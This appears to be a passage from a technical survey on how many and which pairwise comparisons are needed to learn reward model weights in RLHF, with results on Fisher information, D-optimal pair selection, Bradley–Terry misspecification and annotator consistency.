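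For ten features and a distance of 0.05, this is about 13,000. (The argument is for small target distances. At large ones, it already helps to know that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.)

Chen and colleagues give a full proof of this kind for any noise model that is smooth in the margin, and they let the learner choose each pair adaptively. Their main results are lower bounds of order 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴ for curved functions, where a learner has to compare nearby points to measure a slope. But in the family of functions their proof uses, every utility gap is linear in an unknown vector, just as the margin is linear in the weights. Substituting a squared length of at most m gives the order m/ε² again.

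Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, prove a similar limit for a different goal. They measure the reward lost by picking the response with the highest estimated reward, on the prompt where that loss is largest. With d features and T comparisons, any way of choosing pairs has a loss of at least order d/√T on some problem, so quadrupling the number of comparisons only halves this bound. They give a method that matches the limit up to logarithmic factors and chooses all the pairs before any answers are collected.

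A simple example shows why choosing comparisons based on earlier answers adds so little. The learner splits the ten features at random into two groups of five. One option scores 1 on each feature in the first group and 0 on the rest, and the other option does the reverse. The learner asks about many such pairs and fits the weights by maximum likelihood.

| How the learner gets its pairs | Answers for a distance of about 0.05 |
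|---|---|
| Bisection with majority votes (Theorem 10) | up to 87 million |
| Random pairs, features independent and uniform | 86,000 |
| Random five-against-five splits | 13,000 to 16,500 |
| Lower limit for any choice | 13,000 |

The first row guarantees the distance with 95% confidence. The others are root-mean-square figures, and the second and third use the usual large-sample approximation. The random splits come very close to the limit because every feature difference is as long as it can be and the splits cover all directions equally. The factor F(1 − F) hardly matters because it falls only from 0.25 at a tie to 0.197 at the largest possible margin. So under standard Bradley–Terry, a near-tie carries at most about 27% more information than a clear-cut pair of the same length.

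A learner gains coverage by choosing its comparisons. The gain is a constant factor, about six in the table, over random pairs that already cover every direction well. It can be very large over pairs of nearly identical options. If random pairs leave out some direction altogether, the problem is solvable only when the learner chooses the pairs. In all of these cases, halving the target distance still takes four times as many answers.

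Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, had found much the same for a broad class of models that includes logistic regression. They let the learner choose which examples from a fixed pool to label, and measure error by how well the fitted model predicts labels across the pool. With n labels, this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n however the learner chooses, and the choice affects only the constant. A single round of feedback is enough to get close to the best constant. The learner labels a few random examples, makes a rough estimate, and uses it to pick all the rest at once.

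In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) extend the idea to the finished language model. They study direct preference optimization, which trains the model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They give upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, and both bounds depend on the chosen pairs through a single information matrix.

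All of this assumes a fixed noise scale. If the margin is multiplied by β, each answer can carry up to β² times as much information, and at β = 10 the lower limit for the example drops from 13,000 comparisons to 130. As β grows, people answer most random pairs more predictably, so the learner gets less from those answers and near-ties become more valuable by comparison. As β grows without limit, the noise disappears and the logarithmic rate of Theorem 9 returns. For any fixed β, however, bisection is fast only until the cuts come within about 1/β of the true weights. After that, the number of comparisons needed grows with 1/ε² again.

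### What the algorithms take for granted

Both algorithms first choose a feature difference and then need two real options that differ by it. Ge and colleagues assume that the learner can invert φ, turning any list of feature values back into an option, to any precision. They count only questions, so their theorems hold however long the inversion takes. If φ is affine (a linear map plus a constant), linear programming can invert it. Otherwise, they suggest approximate methods such as Newton's.

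This is no problem when the features fully describe the option. Zilberstein and colleagues ask people to compare two heart transplant policies described by six outcomes, such as life years gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list, and the learner can set these outcomes to any values. With text, the features may be hundreds of numbers computed by a neural network. This is a serious problem because there may be no sensible response with exactly the required values, and a person can't meaningfully compare two pieces of gibberish. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, and they end their slides by asking how to make sure that made-up queries are meaningful.

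This affects bisection most, because bisection needs cuts in precise places. A learner that needs only coverage can generate many ordinary responses and select pairs whose features differ a lot and in varied ways, which is closer to what Scheid and colleagues and Han and colleagues propose. This approach requires no inversion, but it can cover only the directions in which the generated responses differ.

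Theorem 10 also assumes that repeated answers are independent. Nobody will answer the same question 1.6 million times, and even two answers may not be independent. Someone who misread a response, or who remembers their first answer, may make the same mistake every time, so the majority answer will also be wrong. Jamieson and Nowak call this persistent noise and point out that no number of repetitions can remove it. They instead decide between two objects by comparing each with others that probably rank between them. This method reliably ranks only some of the objects.

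With linear utilities, another way to vary the question is to add the same amount to every feature of both options. The pairs (0, 0.5, 0.5) against (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.7) against (0.7, 0.2, 0.2) have the same feature difference, so they have the same margin in the model, but a person would see two different questions. The learner could also ask many people the same question. Their mistakes are more likely to be independent, but a majority vote recovers one person's weights only if they all have the same weights.

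## Experiments and annotation practice in reward modelling

The reward model for a chatbot usually ends in a linear layer, whose weights correspond to those in Ge and colleagues' theorems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that developers build the model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the features the network computes for a prompt and response. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 such features and GPT-3 has 12,288.

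This layer's weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, unlike those of the utility function in the theorems. Dominated pairs are uninformative only when the weights are assumed to be nonnegative, so they do affect the fit of an ordinary reward model.

The bigger difference is that developers train the features together with the weights. Doubling a feature and halving its weight leaves every score unchanged, as does any invertible mixing of the features that the weights undo. Distance from the true weights is therefore meaningful only once the features are fixed. Margins are still meaningful because they depend only on the scores.

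Even with frozen features, recovering the weights takes many comparisons. Suppose 4,096 features vary equally in all directions and the margins have a standard deviation of 1. By the Fisher information argument from the previous section, the squared error is at least about 4m/n times the squared length of w. Estimating the direction of w to within 9°, which corresponds to 5% prediction error, would take about 650,000 comparisons. Predicting preferences without recovering the weights can take far fewer comparisons if responses differ mainly along a few directions, because errors in the other directions then rarely change the predicted order of a pair.

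### How developers collect comparisons

Lambert's account of current practice only partly supports Ge and colleagues' comparison of RLHF to active learning. A typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks, with a batch of data each week. A small contract costs about $500,000. Developers sample responses from a recent version of the model they are training. Annotators mark which response they prefer, often on a five-point or eight-point scale, and developers usually convert these ratings to binary choices before fitting the reward model.

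Developers can adapt between batches but not within them. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that a single round of feedback is nearly enough for models of this kind, so this matters less than developers' limited control over which pairs are compared. They mostly choose the prompts and the model that writes the responses, and then take whatever pairs come out.

Responses are sampled from the current model because the reward model must later score that model's responses accurately. This is a good reason, but sampling this way can reduce how much each annotator's answer reveals. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often alike, so the difference between their feature vectors is small. Lambert shows an example from ChatGPT in which the two responses have almost the same content.

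Developers also construct some pairs themselves. To teach a model to follow instructions, they can ask for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then ask for one without that constraint, and label the first poem as the better answer to the full request. This resembles query synthesis, because the developer decides which feature should differ. But the developer also chooses the label, so the pair provides no information about how people trade one feature against another.

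Practice therefore lies between the paper's two settings. If developers select pairs at all, they select them from a pool of sampled responses. Outsiders can't tell how carefully developers choose because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Choosing pairs by Fisher information

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight ways of selecting pairs from a pool of sampled responses. The two best use the Fisher information about the weights of the final linear layer. A pair with feature difference Δ contributes F(1 − F)·ΔΔᵀ, with F estimated from the current reward model. Both methods pick the batch for which the sum of these matrices has the largest determinant, a rule called D-optimality. One also counts the information from earlier batches.

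The determinant is small if the batch provides little information about some direction, so the rule favours batches that cover all directions. It also balances the length of a feature difference against the uncertainty of the answer. A pair with a predicted 90–10 split has F(1 − F) = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a 50–50 split, so its feature difference must be 1.67 times as long to provide the same information.

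Shen and colleagues used Anthropic's datasets on helpful and harmless responses, with 40,000 training prompts and ten responses to each, generated by three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models served as annotators. In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts, chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, and retrained a small neural network on fixed embeddings. They tested how well the network ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and how good its top choice was. Over five repetitions, the two D-optimal rules for choosing pairs gave better and more stable results than the other six with the same number of labels. Smaller batches, with more frequent retraining, also helped.

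One of the losing rules picks the pairs whose predicted split is closest to 50–50, which makes it the benchmark's nearest equivalent to bisection. Its poor performance is consistent with the theory for noisy answers, since selecting only for predicted ties can produce many pairs with short difference vectors.

Comparisons across prompts helped every rule, especially the near-tie rule. In such a comparison, the annotator judges whether one response suits its prompt better than another response suits a different prompt. Responses to different prompts can differ in many more directions than responses to the same prompt, for which features that depend only on the prompt cancel in Δ.

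A reward model can score any two responses, however unrelated, but people may find it hard to say whether a refusal to give medical advice is better than a recipe. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such comparisons would still help if human annotators made them. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method relies on the final layer's embeddings already being informative.

### Little gain over random pairs in online training

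Developers care more about the finished chatbot than the reward model, so *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online direct preference optimization, where the model keeps generating new responses for a judge to compare during training. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, and judges ranging from a small reward model to GPT-5.

Their active learner first picks the prompts where the model's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted margin. In this kind of training, a response's implied reward depends on how much more likely it is under the current model than under the starting model.

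Actively selecting pairs had no consistent advantage over choosing them at random. With a strong reward model as judge, the trained Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version in roughly 50–60% of comparisons under either method. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with active selection.

Active selection of pairs did prevent some collapses in performance. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, it rose by 0.1 points with the first judge and fell by 0.4 with the second. The standard deviations for random pairs were 16 and 14 points, so scores fell sharply in some runs and barely changed in others. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

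This is weak evidence against choosing informative pairs. Picking pairs with large predicted margins is the opposite of bisection, and it favours pairs whose answers the learner can already guess. A similar largest-difference rule did worse than D-optimality in Shen and colleagues' benchmark. Oh and colleagues tested no rule based on coverage, and they measured win rates, which can stay the same while the estimated weights improve. Still, one would expect their result if random responses from the current model already cover most of the directions that matter. In that case, the theory leaves only a constant factor to gain, and 20 times the computing time is a lot for that gain unless human answers are very expensive.

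### Pairs that people can answer

In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that people answer unreliably both when two options are nearly identical and when the options have too little in common.

Like Jamieson and Nowak, they assume that a person prefers whichever option lies closer to an unknown ideal point. The noise in each perceived squared distance grows in proportion to that squared distance. Suppose the ideal lies one unit from the midpoint of a pair, on the line through both options, and the noise parameter is 1. With logistic noise, the chance that the person picks the closer option is then:

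| Distance of each option from the midpoint | Chance of picking the closer option |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 57% |

Their method puts the midpoint of the next pair at the current estimate of the ideal and separates the options along the direction of greatest uncertainty, much like bisection. But it keeps the separation moderate so that the person can answer reliably.

The method did best where it could construct the options directly. In tests that tuned the controller of a simulated robot, it reached lower tracking errors than random queries or selection from a pool. Although it is designed to synthesize queries, it has to select from a pool when the options are text, so for summaries of Reddit posts it chose existing pairs close to the ideal query. It predicted one randomly selected user's preferences about as well as a search through the whole pool, and took much less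 time to select each pair.

### What the fit recovers when Bradley–Terry is wrong

If people's answers depend on how far apart the options are, Bradley–Terry is the wrong noise model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting it still has a well-defined target. With enough data, the fitted scores are the ones whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs in the data.

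The average depends on how often each pair appears. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time. No set of scores can produce these rates, because the gap between the scores of A and C must be the sum of the other two gaps.

| Pairs in the data | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Fit to all three pairs, equally often | 66% | 66% | 80% |
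| Fit to A–B and B–C only | 73% | 73% | 88% |

When the model is wrong, a learner that chooses its own pairs also changes what it is estimating. This problem doesn't arise in the paper's theorems about active learning, because they assume that the learner knows F.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on synthetic data by distorting the choice probabilities in a way that should leave the best-fitting scores unchanged. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to those scores with or without the distortion. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points without distortion and 6.6 points with it, and more data can't remove all of the error in the distorted case.

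They also say that Bradley–Terry is appropriate when, given the prompt, the winning and losing responses could have come from two independent sources, one of which produces better responses. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. If developers make the winner by editing the loser, the two are not independent and the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong.

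How quickly the fit improves depends on margins and on what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which in the linear case is the smallest eigenvalue used earlier to measure coverage. They bound accuracy from below, for any threshold k, by

(share of pairs with margin at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity),

where complexity measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as data accumulate. Doubling the threshold divides the second term by four, but fewer pairs clear the threshold.

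In their synthetic tests, a small neural network learned to rank 16 items. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, made the network considerably more accurate when comparisons were scarce. When the losing items were all very bad or all very good, connectivity fell, and low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy. Raising connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough that connectivity was limiting accuracy.

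They then trained a linear layer on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets. They tested every version on responses from UltraFeedback and used another reward model to determine the correct order.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
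| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good results require both large margins and good connectivity. The table supports this only loosely. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and a slightly smaller margin, yet its accuracy is no worse. UltraFeedback also has the advantage that its training and test pairs come from the same source. Since the margins are learned, they may reflect the fitted scale as much as how strongly people feel.

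### Equal accuracy, different training

These accuracy figures measure only whether the reward model ranks two responses correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show that accuracy isn't enough to predict how well reinforcement learning will go. Training also depends on reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among the responses the language model is likely to give to a prompt. If those responses get nearly the same score, the language model has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least on the order of the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger.

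To test this, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label pairs. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the language model and from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which keeps the responses in the same order but shrinks the differences between their scores. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they used each to train Pythia-2.8B.

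| Reward | Accuracy on the model's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Learned from a half-and-half mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Learned from UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Compressed true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The last two rewards are both perfectly accurate, but training was slower with the compressed one, which also raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate learned models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the experiment deliberately included an accurate reward with low variance, and there were only a handful of rewards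 to compare. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

Low prediction error is therefore not enough for a reward model used in reinforcement learning. Recovering the weights is a better goal because it also gets the margins right, but for the first couple of passes here, a learned reward worked better than the true reward that perfect recovery would have given. Accuracy mattered more later, when gains from the learned rewards levelled off and the language model could begin to exploit their mistakes. It also matters more for other uses, such as generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest score, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, whatever its variance.

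The experiment also supports the practice of collecting comparisons on the current model's responses. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the responses it would have to score. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on the language model, so one cannot choose it from a single benchmark score.

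### How often annotators reverse themselves

Theorem 10 uses repeated questions to average away mistakes. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence of how consistently people answer when asked twice. Participants compared chatbot responses that used stored information about them. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Answers of "slightly better" were less consistent than answers of "much better", and the researchers used only the "much better" answers to test their models.

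If a person picks the better response with probability p each time, independently, then two of their answers to the same comparison agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, and the majority of seven answers would then be right more than 95% of the time. Under standard Bradley–Terry, p cannot exceed 0.73, so agreement cannot exceed 61%. The observed rate suggests that people are more consistent than this, but with 75 comparisons the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the rate doesn't rule out the standard scale.

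People would also agree with themselves 68% of the time if they were certain about 36% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 64%. Repeating questions would then be useless, because the answers to the first group would never change and the second group would have no preference to find. The difference between "slightly better" and "much better" suggests that the truth lies somewhere in between, with errors concentrated in the close comparisons, where bisection uses most of its questions.

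*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found inconsistency on a larger scale by comparing the scores that the same annotator gave to very similar prompts and responses. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on responses from many language models, the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in more than half of these cases. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. These differences suggest that inconsistency is normal among annotators, but they are not strictly reversals, because similar prompts can deserve different scores and a change in a rating need not change which of two responses someone prefers.

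Persistent mistakes, which repetition cannot remove, would not show up as reversals. Lambert lists several biases that could cause them, including preferences for long responses, certain formatting and flattery. An annotator who always picks the longer response would make the same choice each time they saw the same pair.
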